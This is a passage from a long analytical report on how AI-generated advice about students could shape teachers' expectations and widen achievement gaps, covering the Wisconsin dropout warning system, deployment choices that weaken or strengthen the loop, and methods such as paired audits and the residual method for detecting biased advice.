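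Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 students. They used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the effect of a label, comparing students just on either side of the line between two categories. These students had almost the same scores, so any sudden difference in graduation rates at the line should come from the label.

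| Change in label | Change in on-time graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both are also consistent with no effect. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles in the state. The results were similar for non-white students and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

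The loop predicts that a worse label will harm students unless it also brings them help. About 83% of moderate-risk students graduated on time, so graduation has an SD of about 0.38. If the high-risk label lowered every teacher's expectation by half an SD and did nothing else, an *e* of 0.15 would lower the graduation rate by about three percentage points, which is just outside the confidence interval. A fall of 0.2 SD in expectations would lower it by about one point, too small an effect for the study to have detected.

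The estimate combines any harm from lower expectations with any benefit from extra support, and nobody can separate them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Some former students thought such labels did harm. Kennise Perry, interviewed in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), believed her schools had probably considered her high-risk. She credited her success to people who gave her a second chance, and said the labels deny students that chance. Accounts like hers can't show how common the harm was, but the statistical estimate is too imprecise to contradict them.

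Comparing students near a cutoff also misses any effect a system has on everyone. Counsellors who saw scores for a whole year group might have become more pessimistic about students in every category. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of a school scholarship. Receiving it had a positive effect, but sixth-graders' responses to the merit cutoff appear to have lowered later achievement, so the policy as a whole may have been undesirable.

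DEWS also gave white students lower scores than non-white students who were equally likely to graduate. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white students scored around 35 and non-white students around 60. The system underestimated both groups, but white students more. This difference harmed white students if low scores reduce expectations, but if schools help the lowest-scoring students first, non-white students would get help later than white students with the same risk.

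The system is a real example of carry-over. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that preliminary scores at the start of each school year used the student's latest state test results and the previous year's DEWS score, and that final scores replaced them later in the year. The new advice was therefore partly based on the old advice for the first months, when teachers know their students least. The department does not give the weight of the earlier score, so *c* remains unknown. It withdrew the DEWS data in October 2023 while it considered the future of its early-warning systems.

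Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether individual scores were useful. Among students picked out by a model that used only school and district data, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% when the model also used individual data. They argue that either group would be a sensible target for support, since both had plenty of room to improve. So in Wisconsin, where rich and poor students mostly attend different schools, a warning system might provide much of its benefit without giving anyone a prediction about a particular child.

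### Newer evaluations of risk flags

CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024) summarises Yusuf Canbolat's more recent evaluation of a warning system with the same kind of flag, in a large urban district in the south-eastern United States. The evaluation used the same kind of comparison as in Wisconsin. The system reduced chronic absence by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, among socioeconomically advantaged students, but had no significant effect among disadvantaged students.

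If the flag had no effect on disadvantaged students, it widened the gap in chronic absence between them and other students by 1.3 points, or about 0.05 SD. That is more than ten times the central estimate for achievement, and it could happen without skewed advice. However, the summary doesn't include a figure for disadvantaged students, and the difference between the two groups' effects may be due to chance even though only one effect was statistically significant. Canbolat's result is also about absence rather than learning.

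Trials at universities show that the effect of a warning depends heavily on the response to it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that combined risk alerts with intensive advising at eleven institutions. The combination raised graduation rates by seven percentage points at Georgia State University, but none of the other ten institutions had significant gains. A German university took a much cheaper approach and emailed warnings to students at risk of dropping out. *Keeping an Eye on Students* reports that the emails had no significant effect on average, and that the probability of dropping out increased slightly in structured programmes.

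None of these studies isolates teachers' expectations. They compare a flag with no flag, or a whole programme with ordinary practice, so they can't confirm an effect as small as 0.003 SD. Larger trials may at least narrow the range of possible harm and benefit. The World Bank's *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (2025) describes such a trial across 4,000 schools in Guatemala.

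### Comparison with existing gaps and a year's learning

For comparison, Hill and Jones's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* found that North Carolina students scored 0.007 SD higher when their teacher was of the same race. The central plateau of 0.004 SD is a little over half as large as that difference, and the high plateau of 0.04 SD is almost six times as large.

Gaps can also be expressed as learning time. As a rule of thumb, students in later elementary school gain about 0.4 SD in a school year of 180 days. On that basis, the central plateau equals about two days of school and the high plateau about 18. If teachers entered nothing but social class every year, the gap would equal about 48 days.

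Existing inequalities are much larger. In Wisconsin in 2019–20, over 94% of white students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. If graduation depended on a single, normally distributed underlying score, the two groups' averages would be about 0.9 SD apart. Lowering the Black students' average by the central plateau would reduce their graduation rate by 0.14 percentage points. Lowering it by the high plateau would reduce the rate by about 1.3 points, or 7% of the existing gap in graduation rates.

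Small average reductions can still affect many people. In a group of 10,000 students with a 75% graduation rate, those reductions would mean about 14 fewer graduates in the central case and about 130 in the high case. A school with 50 such students could not detect either reduction.

### When effects are uneven

The model assumes that expectations affect both groups equally, which the North Carolina results mostly support. The effect of each level of teacher expectation was 0.063 SD for students in the lowest fifth of earlier scores and 0.086 SD for those in the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for girls than for boys (0.076 SD compared with 0.059 SD), but this difference would not change the estimate much.

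If one group is more susceptible to teachers' expectations, a tool could open a gap without any skew. Suppose accurate forecasts lower teachers' expectations of every student by 0.1 SD. If *e* is 0.15 for one group and 0.30 for the other, achievement falls by 0.015 SD in the first group and 0.030 SD in the second. The gap of 0.015 SD is five times the central first-year figure.

If all of a student's teachers use the same tool, the effect might be up to two-thirds larger, which would raise the central estimate of the first-year gap from 0.003 to 0.005 SD.

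Teachers may also respond to categories rather than to small differences in advice. Suppose a tool flags the lowest 11% of students, as Wisconsin's did, and a skew lowers one group's scores by 0.1 SD. About 13% of that group would then be flagged. If each flag lowers the teacher's expectation by one SD, the group's average expectation falls by 0.02 SD, the same as in the central case. Cutoffs can therefore leave the average gap unchanged while concentrating the harm on the extra 2% of students, who would each lose 0.15 SD in a year instead of 0.003.

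### Course placement

The most serious objection to a low estimate is that course placement can make a brief difference last. Raudenbush illustrated this with an academic track that admits the top half of pupils. Based on the experiments in which teachers had not met the children before the false prediction, 58% of the favoured children and 42% of the others would qualify. The method behind those percentages slightly overstates the gap, since a difference of 0.32 SD gives about 56% and 44% if scores are normally distributed.

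The same calculation can convert the model's gaps into effects on placement. Near the middle of the distribution, each 0.1 SD shift moves about 4% of a group across a cutoff. A group would therefore lose about two places per 1,000 students at the central plateau and about 16 at the high plateau.

Skewed advice can have a much larger effect if the school uses it to place students. With a skew of 0.1 SD, about 40 students per 1,000 would miss the course because of the advice, even if no one had learned less and their teachers' expectations had not changed.

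*Getting to Algebra for All* describes how Wake County, a North Carolina school district, used a model to predict each student's chance of passing the state algebra exam and recommended Algebra I to eighth-graders with a chance of at least 70%. In *Objective course placement and college readiness*, Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2017) found that the district's accelerated maths track had no clear effect on test scores and lowered course grades in middle school, but raised the chance of taking and passing geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points. The placement rule also reduced the influence of race and income on who took the courses, so a prediction can make placement fairer than the judgment it replaces.

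If those results applied to the 40 students who missed the course, about 12 fewer would pass geometry in ninth grade. In California middle schools with similar cutoffs, taking algebra in eighth grade raised enrolment in advanced maths by 30 percentage points in ninth grade, and the effect was still 16 points in eleventh. Maths scores in tenth grade rose by only 0.05 SD, so a model of test scores would miss most of what these students gained or lost.

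Labels and placements can also affect whether students continue their education. *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2016) compared urban, low-income students whose test scores were close to a cutoff and found that a more positive label had persistent effects on their decisions about college. *How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (Godfrey, 2025) describes placement in remedial college courses as a self-fulfilling prophecy for many students, because it reduces their chances of passing and the number of credits they earn.

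Placement could outweigh the effect of expectations even when measured by test scores alone. If 40 students per 1,000 miss a course and each loses 0.05 SD, the group's average falls by 0.002 SD, slightly less than the central first-year gap. But students in a lower track may fall further behind every year. If they lost 0.05 SD a year and none of the loss faded, the average gap would reach 0.01 SD after five years, more than twice the central plateau.

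## Deployment choices that weaken or strengthen the loop

Schools can use AI advice for more than course placement, and the same tool can open a large gap or a very small one depending on how a school uses it. The school or its supplier decides what information the tool receives, when the teacher sees the result, what the result recommends and how long it stays in the record. Each decision affects a different quantity in the model from the previous section. The evidence for some of the choices below comes from experiments, though rarely in classrooms, while for others it is inferred from research on related questions.

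| Quantity | Choice that should weaken the loop | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skew (*b*) | Enter concrete results instead of vague descriptions | Experiment on AI models |
| Skew (*b*) | Remove names and group labels | Experiments on AI models, with partial success |
| Uptake (*w*) | Hold back forecasts until the teacher knows the student | Inferred from experiments with false predictions |
| Uptake (*w*) | Record the teacher's own judgment first | Mostly inferred |
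| Uptake (*w*) | State how often the tool is wrong | Laboratory experiment |
| Effect (*e*) | Suggest a next task or extra help, and avoid ability labels | Inferred |
| Carry-over (*c*) | Let flags expire and keep them from the next teacher | Inferred |
| Carry-over (*c*) | Keep earlier AI output out of the tool's inputs | Experiments on AI graders |

### Better information and fewer labels

Giving the models concrete figures cut the average bias almost threefold in the counselling experiment, but adding more text did not always help. In college counselling, the models rated Asian girls 0.36 points above the control when given only the label, and 0.46 points above it when the vignette added that the student was a typical junior who did the work. Requesting recent results on a form is therefore likely to reduce bias more than providing a larger comment box.

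Adamczyk and colleagues recommend that educational tools ask for detailed, objective information, but leave open whether doing so would make the tools less biased in practice. DeepSeek Reasoner did not improve when given figures, so a school would need to test the model it plans to use.

Externally marked test results are safer to enter than behaviour records, for the reasons given earlier.

Removing names and group labels is easy, and MagicSchool already tells teachers to leave names out. It should reduce the skew, since names alone affected feedback less than explicit labels did. It won't eliminate the skew, because other information can stand in for the label. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* cites work by Hardy that found racial bias in language models' ratings of classroom teaching even when the models did not know the teacher's race. In a student's record, the neighbourhood, the school or the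 student's own writing could reveal much of what the label would.

Some of these proxies are also useful. Without the information that a boy is learning English, a tool can't suggest help with vocabulary. Removing race from a request for a maths plan makes sense, but removing everything that correlates with race would leave the tool with little information.

### When the teacher sees the advice

Raudenbush found that false predictions had little effect once teachers had known their pupils for a couple of weeks, so a school could hold back forecasts, such as a prediction that a student will fail in June, for the first month. Teachers should still be told on the first day if a student can't read the textbook without glasses.

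A tool can also ask the teacher for her own judgment before it shows the advice, but this offers limited protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment on medical images, participants always made their own estimate first, yet the AI's prediction had an average weight of about 0.51 in their final answer. Its weight rose under time pressure, so the advice may sway a teacher more when she has 30 reports to finish in an evening. Because everyone made a first estimate, the experiment can't show how much doing so reduced the AI's weight.

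Other designs make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes these "cognitive forcing functions" as an attempt to reduce overreliance, but warns that a system can still direct the attention of the person who makes the final decision.

Dutch schools have used a version of the judgment-first approach for years. In March, primary teachers recommend one of nine secondary tracks or combined tracks for each student. Students then take a computer-marked national test. If the score points to a higher track, the teacher must by law consider raising the recommendation but may decide not to. In 2015 and 2016, more than 40% of the students who could move up scored high enough for this reconsideration.

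*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) compares students who just reached the score required before a track recommendation can be revised with students who missed it by one point. It focuses on students who would finish whichever track they started, so the recommendation decides their outcome. The chance to revise moved at least 6% of these students to a more demanding track that they could complete. It also moved up at least 7% of the students who would end up in the lower track anyway, and who therefore faced a disruptive change later. The recommendations became fairer to immigrant and low-income students.

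This comparison measures the value of the test score, so it can't show whether it matters which comes first, the teacher's judgment or the score. The rule that a score can only raise a recommendation may be more useful for AI advice. An AI tool with the same restriction could not lower a teacher's expectations of any student. A gap could still open if the tool overrated affluent students, because teachers would raise their expectations of those students more than of others.

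### Uncertainty, evidence and recommendations

An experiment by Vicente and Matute directly supports stating a tool's error rate. Their "20% wrong" warning more than halved the errors people made while following bad advice. But a single error rate for all students wouldn't show a teacher whether the tool is biased, because a tool can be right 80% of the time overall and still underrate one group.

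A tool could also show evidence without recommending anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that gives a recommendation with a design that helps people assess hypotheses. Without recommendations, people required strong evidence before giving a positive answer. Recommendations led them to accept weaker evidence but made them no better at telling correct cases from incorrect ones. Knowledge of the task improved this ability but did not affect how much evidence people required. By analogy, an experienced teacher might judge students well and still let a tool shift her standard for calling one of them "at risk".

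### Suggesting help instead of labelling ability

An AI tool could report the same maths results to Maya's teacher in two ways. It could describe her as a low-ability student, or it could report that she got six of this week's eight fraction problems wrong and suggest ten minutes with a number line before Thursday's lesson. The second report gives her teacher something to do and implies little about what she can achieve by June.

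No trial appears to have compared these two kinds of message in classrooms. The case for the second rests on earlier evidence that expectations have the most effect where teachers give students different work and treatment. A suggestion that adds help without changing the student's core work should therefore have a lower *e* than a label that leads to easier work.

A tool that suggests each student's next task can, in effect, sort students into ability groups. If it gives one student an easier worksheet every week, by spring she will have covered less maths than her classmates, even though nobody called her a low-ability student. One safeguard is to let the tool add tasks but not remove grade-level ones.

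What students themselves read also matters. *Great Expectations?*, by Asim, Jain and Khandelwal, reports an experiment with 1,537 students at 15 private schools in Pakistan. Teachers wrote two target scores for each student, the minimum they expected and a more ambitious score they thought achievable. The researchers then emailed some students one of the two targets. Teachers did not know who had received a message, so they could not treat those students differently.

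| Message | Effect on maths score, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Either target | 0.21 |
| The ambitious target | 0.27 |
| The student's previous score only | 0.18 |

Messages giving a student's previous score had a similar effect to those setting a target, which suggests that much of the benefit came from students feeling noticed. Neither kind of message had a significant average effect after 12 to 18 months, though gains lasted among students whose target was well above their earlier score. The experiment included no discouraging targets, so it can't show how much harm one would do. The results are still a reason to word AI messages to students around ambitious goals.

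### What the next teacher and the next model receive

A tool's flags could expire, so that a flag for missing six days in October disappears at Christmas unless the student misses more. Any later flag would then depend on new events, whereas Wisconsin's dropout system began each year with a preliminary score based partly on the previous year's. Schools could also withhold AI forecasts from a student's next teacher. This would preserve the fresh start that makes most mistaken expectations fade, but the teacher may take weeks to rediscover a real problem. Withholding information suits forecasts and ability ratings better than records of needs, because a need such as a hearing impairment continues from year to year.

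Two studies of AI graders suggest keeping earlier output out of the tool's inputs. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) asked language models to score work from 0 to 5. In one version, the researchers added a random number below the pass mark of 4 and presented it as a genuine earlier score. The paper concludes that such scores make the new evaluation less independent. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier exchanges in the same session could bias marks on graduate software-engineering students' reports, and it recommends a separate session for each submission. If a teacher pastes a whole class's essays into one chat, the first student's mark may affect the tenth's.

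The grading study has yet to test whether telling the model to ignore the history works, so deleting the history is the safer option.

Leaving out teachers' grades is harder to justify. By the earlier estimate, perceptual bias in grades carries only about 3% of an AI error into the next forecast. Grades also contain information that tests miss. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) found that algorithms using high-school grades as well as placement tests predicted college performance better than the usual tests alone. To reduce carry-over, a school should first remove last year's AI forecasts and AI-written reports, then perhaps behaviour notes, and only then consider removing grades.

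### Two uses of one model

Suppose two schools buy the same AI model. One uses it in August to give every student an ability label, which teachers see before they meet the class and which stays in the record. The other uses it to suggest short-lived next steps based on recent work. The values below are assumptions chosen to show the contrast. Both cases use an *e* of 0.15, a persistence of 0.5 and no amplification.

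| | Ability label | Short-lived suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skew (*b*) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Uptake (*w*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Carry-over (*c*) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gap after one year, in SDs | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
| Gap after five years | 0.128 | 0.0087 |
| Plateau | 0.144 | 0.009 |

The plateau for the label is (0.15 × 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.144 SD, which is 16 times the plateau for the suggestion. On a test with an SD of 100, the gaps would settle at 14.4 and 0.9 points. The ratio does not depend on *e* or *p*, since both schools have the same values, so lowering persistence to 0.3 reduces the plateaus to 0.103 and 0.006 SD but leaves the ratio at 16.

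Changing only one feature of the label would lower the plateau, though by less than changing them all. Ending the carry-over would halve it to 0.072 SD. Lowering uptake to 0.3 would reduce it to 0.054 SD, and lowering the skew to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.048 SD.

An uptake of 0.8 is well above the 0.3 to 0.5 that seemed plausible for advice about students a teacher has not met. It fits a school where the head endorses the labels and teachers use them to group students. At an uptake of 0.5, the label's plateau would be 0.09 SD, still ten times the suggestion's. The comparison leaves out any good that either tool does, as well as the direct effect of the work each tool assigns, which could make the suggestion worse than it looks.

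### What a school loses by withholding advice

Every restriction on a tool's advice also restricts accurate information, and teachers' own judgments can be biased. A tool that is less biased than the teacher can narrow the gap between what she expects of different groups of students. Reducing how often teachers follow the tool's advice can therefore harm students as well as protect them.

Teachers can miss students who qualify for gifted programmes, as happened in a large Florida school district. Until 2005, the district found candidates through referrals by parents and teachers. It then began giving all second-graders a nonverbal test that took less than an hour, and sent high scorers for a full IQ test. The programme's IQ thresholds did not change. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared third-graders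 before and after the change, and also adjusted the comparison for existing trends.

| Students | Gifted before | Gifted after | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Low-income or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | 174% |
| All others | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 12% |

Many of the students newly identified by the screening were not borderline. Disadvantaged students could qualify with an IQ of 116 instead of the usual 130, but a fifth of those it found scored at least 130. The district suspended the programme in 2010 because of financial pressure. By 2011 the share of students identified as gifted had returned to its old level, so five years of screening had apparently not taught teachers and parents to find these students themselves.

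This is strong evidence that outside information can correct biased referrals, although it comes from one district with a lower threshold for disadvantaged students. It is weaker evidence that an AI tool could do the same. Among disadvantaged gifted students, those found through screening had about the same IQ as those whom adults would have referred anyway, but their state test scores were 0.35 SD lower. A model that relied on grades and state tests might have missed them too. The screening test worked because it gave the school new information. It also carried little risk for students who scored low, since parents and teachers could still refer them.

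Bergman and colleagues tested a closer parallel to AI advice. They randomly assigned 12,526 students at seven community colleges in New York to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm that predicted whether they would pass a college-level course. The algorithm placed 15% of students in a higher maths course than the test would have and 8% in a lower one. In English, it placed 49% higher and 6% lower. Pass rates did not fall. Most gaps between groups narrowed, but Hispanic students' access to college-level maths increased less than white students' did, although the algorithm used no information about ethnicity.

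The experiment used the algorithm in place of a test, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would be fairer than a teacher. Each college chose its own cut-off, and a stricter one could have kept more students out of college-level courses.

Letting people overrule accurate advice can reintroduce their bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In a separate study of sentencing, race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

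Few researchers have tested whether data tools make teachers fairer, although companies and researchers often promote these tools as a way to improve teachers' decisions. In *Is it time we get real?*, Gauthier, Rizvi and colleagues (2022) searched five databases and found 359 records, but only two relevant studies, both by the same team.

The objection is a sound argument against banning AI advice, but it doesn't justify ability labels. Universal screening and the Dutch reform both used new, standardised information mainly to open opportunities for students whom adults had underrated. A school could use AI the same way, by asking it which students' recent work is better than their current course or group would suggest.

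### Training teachers to expect more

Schools can also try to change expectations without changing the software. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers’ expectations and student achievement* (de Boer, Timmermans and van der Werf, 2018) reviewed 19 such interventions. Some trained teachers to change their behaviour, some taught them about expectancy effects and others addressed the beliefs behind low expectations. On average, the interventions raised expectations by 0.38 SD and achievement by 0.30 SD. The type of training seemed to matter less than whether teachers supported it, though there were too few studies to test this properly.

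These averages are far larger than the effects estimated for AI advice, and changed beliefs can't fully explain them. If they did, *e* would be 0.30 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.8, five times the working value. The training probably also improved teaching, and the averages may include inflated results from small studies.

New Zealand's Teacher Expectation Project supports the same point. Researchers randomly assigned 84 teachers either to a control group or to workshops on what high-expectation teachers do, such as how they group students, set goals and create a warm classroom. Maths results improved more in the trained teachers' classes. An account of the project published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology concludes that all teachers can raise achievement by adopting these practices. A later analysis put the effects at correlations of 0.61 to 0.87, equivalent to a *d* of at least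 1.5, which is too large to be believable as an ordinary student's extra progress in a year.

*A Scalable, Theory-Based Intervention to Influence Teachers’ Student Engagement Practices* reports a newer trial in Texas with a stronger comparison group, covering 152 maths teachers and 12,432 students in grades 6 to 9. The main programme coached teachers to change how they talked about mistakes, confusion and grades, so that lessons would focus on learning instead of judgment. Teachers in the control group got a similar programme about memory and attention, so extra coaching alone cannot explain the result. The main programme changed teachers' beliefs and behaviour by 0.14 to 0.51 SD, and their students gained the equivalent of about four extra months of maths learning. The programme cost about $25 per student per year.

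Training that helps every student equally leaves the gap between groups unchanged. FutureEd's *Helping Teachers Help Students, Inexpensively* reports that training in Texas had slightly larger effects for Black students, which narrowed the gap with white students by 35% in the trained teachers' classes. A slight difference in effects can narrow a gap by that much only if the gap was fairly small to begin with. The researchers call for replication in larger samples. Even so, training has better evidence of improving learning than any of the software settings described above, and a school can use both.

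### Why a teacher's review is a weak safeguard

Companies often rely on teachers to catch bad advice. After Common Sense Media found racial differences in behaviour plans, MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that it was working on ways to encourage teachers to review AI output more closely. Teachers who review the output will notice some errors, such as a plan that gives the wrong grade level or a forecast that ignores a month in hospital.

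Skew can be hard to see because each piece of advice can be reasonable on its own. In Hardy's test of Khanmigo, 29% of the White student's plans recommended outside tutoring, compared with 4% of the Black student's. A plan without tutoring would not look suspicious for either student, since 71% of the White student's plans lacked it too. Smaller differences are even harder to see. If advice is skewed by 0.1 standard deviations and a teacher compares two students with the same record, one from each group, the student from the favoured group will have the better advice only about 53% of the time.

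Reviewers also adopt a tool's bias when they could have judged fairly without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. The applicants for each job were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Participants showed little bias when they chose on their own, but their choices mirrored the AI's bias when they saw its recommendations. Even when the AI was severely biased, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations, according to the trade news site HR Dive. A teacher who reviews a draft about a new student in August is in a similar position, though judging a familiar student is different from choosing between strangers' résumés.

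*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision from people who review a system's overall performance. A teacher who approves plans one at a time is doing the first job, but only the second can reveal a pattern across students. The book also argues that naming someone as responsible means little if that person neither understands the system nor can change it. A teacher who corrects one student's plan still can't change the tool that will write later plans.

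Showing reviewers the AI's overall pattern of bias may help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a visual explanation of the AI's bias. As the title states, the explanations made decisions fairer. A school tool could similarly warn teachers that, in tests, it recommended tutoring less often for Black students than for other students with the same record. Someone would first have to measure that difference.

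## How schools and researchers could detect the loop

Test scores alone will rarely reveal harm from skewed advice, because the advice may widen the gap between groups only slightly. Suppose a tool's advice differs by 0.3 SD between two groups of students with the same records, and teachers adopt the whole difference in their expectations. If a 1 SD difference in expectations changes achievement by 0.15 SD over a year, the achievement gap after that year is only 0.045 SD.

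To detect that, a researcher could compare schools that use the tool with schools that don't, and check whether the gap between the groups is wider where teachers have the tool. This involves four sets of students, one from each group in each kind of school. If the sets are equal in size, the study needs a total of

*N* = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

students, where *d* is the difference between the two gaps in SDs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a *d* of 0.045, *N* is about 62,000.

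The skew in the advice is much easier to detect. Comparing the advice for two groups takes

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *b*²

cases in each group, or about 175 for a skew of 0.3 SD. The researcher can also invent these cases, whereas the 62,000 students have to be real.

| Difference between the gaps, in SDs | Where it comes from | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Central case after one year | 14 million |
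| 0.020 | High case after one year | 314,000 |
| 0.040 | High case, plateau | 78,000 |
| 0.045 | Skew of 0.3 SD, fully adopted | 62,000 |

Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the number of students a study needs. If earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with this year's scores, they explain about half of the variation, and 32,000 students are enough to detect a difference of 0.045 SD. Variation between schools raises the number again. If each school has 50 students from each group, and the true gap between the groups varies across schools with an SD of 0.1, the study needs about 47,000 students in 472 schools, even after adjusting for earlier scores.

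A study that large could still mislead, because a new curriculum or a change in intake can also widen a gap. Measuring each link separately is more practical, and it also helps a school find what to fix.

### A paired audit of the advice

A school or district can audit a tool without using any real student's record.

1. List the decisions for which teachers use the tool, such as tutoring or course placement, and invent student records with as much detail as teachers normally enter.
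2. Copy each record, changing only the group marker. Include a copy with no marker, and try several kinds of marker, such as a name, a database field and a remark by the teacher.
3. Run every copy several times through the product that teachers use, starting a new session each time.
4. Turn the advice into numbers. For a plan, this could be a yes or no for tutoring, or a rating by teachers who cannot see the marker.
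5. Subtract one group's result from the other's within each record, then average the differences.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Keep the records, and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions.

Using copies of the same record reduces the number of cases needed, because differences between records cancel out. If the scores for the two copies correlate at 0.8, detecting a skew of 0.3 SD takes about 35 pairs, and detecting one of 0.1 SD takes 314. A weaker correlation would require more pairs in both cases.

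Running the same prompt several times shows how much a tool's advice varies by chance. Adamczyk and colleagues ran one of their six models five times on their least detailed vignettes, collecting 22,500 answers. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated answers agree, was 0.89 out of 1. They considered this high enough to run the main experiment only once. The result may not hold for a school's own tool, because the check covered one model giving single-letter answers, and a written support plan can vary in many more ways.

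To account for chance variation in essay feedback, Du and colleagues sent 300 unchanged essays through the models again and used the difference between the two sets of feedback as a baseline. They measured differences with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also used permutation tests, which shuffle the labels many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. These methods can show that feedback changed, but someone still has to read it to judge whether it got worse.

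Fewer than 1% of the words in these essays were gendered, and an audit that varies only the name at the top of an essay would miss them.

An audit of five decisions and four groups makes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level, chance alone should produce about one apparent skew. Adamczyk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no skew. The smallest *p*-value is compared with 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05 × 2/20 = 0.005, and so on. The auditor accepts every result up to the last one that is at or below its threshold. If only five results have *p*-values below 0.05, and these are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the auditor accepts the first two.

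Some differences that remain are harmless, such as extra vocabulary practice for a student who is learning English. A swapped word can also make a sentence odd, so that the model reacts to the odd wording rather than to gender. Conversely, a tool that is biased in use can pass the test, because the invented records lack the proxies for background that real records contain.

Privacy rules and small group sizes hardly affect this audit. A school with only three Hispanic boys can test the AI's advice for Hispanic boys as thoroughly as the advice for any other group.

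### Logging expectations before and after the advice

To measure uptake, a school can ask teachers what score they expect each student to get in June, show them the tool's forecast, and ask again two weeks later. Uptake is how far a teacher's expectation moves toward the forecast, as a fraction of the initial gap between them. If a teacher first expects 500, the tool forecasts 400, and she then expects 480, her uptake is 0.2.

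Averaging this over a class exaggerates uptake, because ratings contain chance errors. A rating that was too low in September will tend to be higher in October. The forecast will usually be above the low rating too, so the teacher seems to have moved towards the tool's forecast. Suppose each rating has a chance error of 0.3 SD, and the distance between forecasts and first ratings has an SD of 0.6. A teacher who never looked at the tool would then have an apparent uptake of 0.3² / 0.6² = 0.25, which is larger than the working value of 0.2.

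The remedy is to withhold the forecast for a random half of the students until after the second rating. If apparent uptake is 0.40 for students whose forecasts the teacher saw and 0.25 for the rest, the real figure is

*w* = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

This comparison also removes changes caused by new information, such as a test the teacher marked between the two ratings. With the errors assumed here, detecting an uptake of 0.2 takes roughly 600 students, or 22 classes of 28, and more if teachers differ greatly.

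The result covers advice in general, so a researcher would ideally check whether teachers' expectations of each student group also shift in the direction the audit found.

For each student, a district needs two ratings, the forecast, and a record of who saw the forecast. Teachers may write what they think the head teacher wants to read, so the district should keep these records out of staff appraisals. It should also avoid reporting results by group for a single class, because a group may have only two or three students, and their average would reveal what the teacher thinks of each.

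### The residual method

Good advice changes teachers' expectations by making them more accurate, so a change isn't necessarily a problem. Researchers isolate the inaccurate part of an expectation with the residual method, which Madon, Jussim and Eccles proposed in 1997 and Gentrup and colleagues applied to the German first-graders. The residual is the teacher's actual rating of a student minus the rating predicted from the student's test results, ability and motivation.

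Suppose a district finds that, on a five-point scale,

predicted rating = 3.3 + 0.5 × test score + 0.2 × motivation

with test scores and motivation in SDs from the average. Four students might look like this.

| Student | Group | Test score | Motivation | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | 0 | +0.5 | 3.4 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Amir | A | −1.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2 | −0.8 |
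| Leo | B | 0 | +0.5 | 3.4 | 4 | +0.6 |
| Ella | B | +1.0 | +1.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |

Maya and Leo have identical records, but their teachers rate them a point apart. The average residual is −0.6 in group A and +0.3 in group B, a difference of 0.9 points. Four students are too few to support a conclusion, but the same calculation can be used with 4,000.

The rule must leave out race, gender and family background. If it included them, it would predict lower ratings for any group that teachers underrate, and the residuals would no longer reveal the bias. Gentrup and colleagues also left background out at this stage, because they argued it should be irrelevant in a merit-based school system. They added it later, when they estimated the effect of the residuals on achievement, because family background can also affect how much a child learns.

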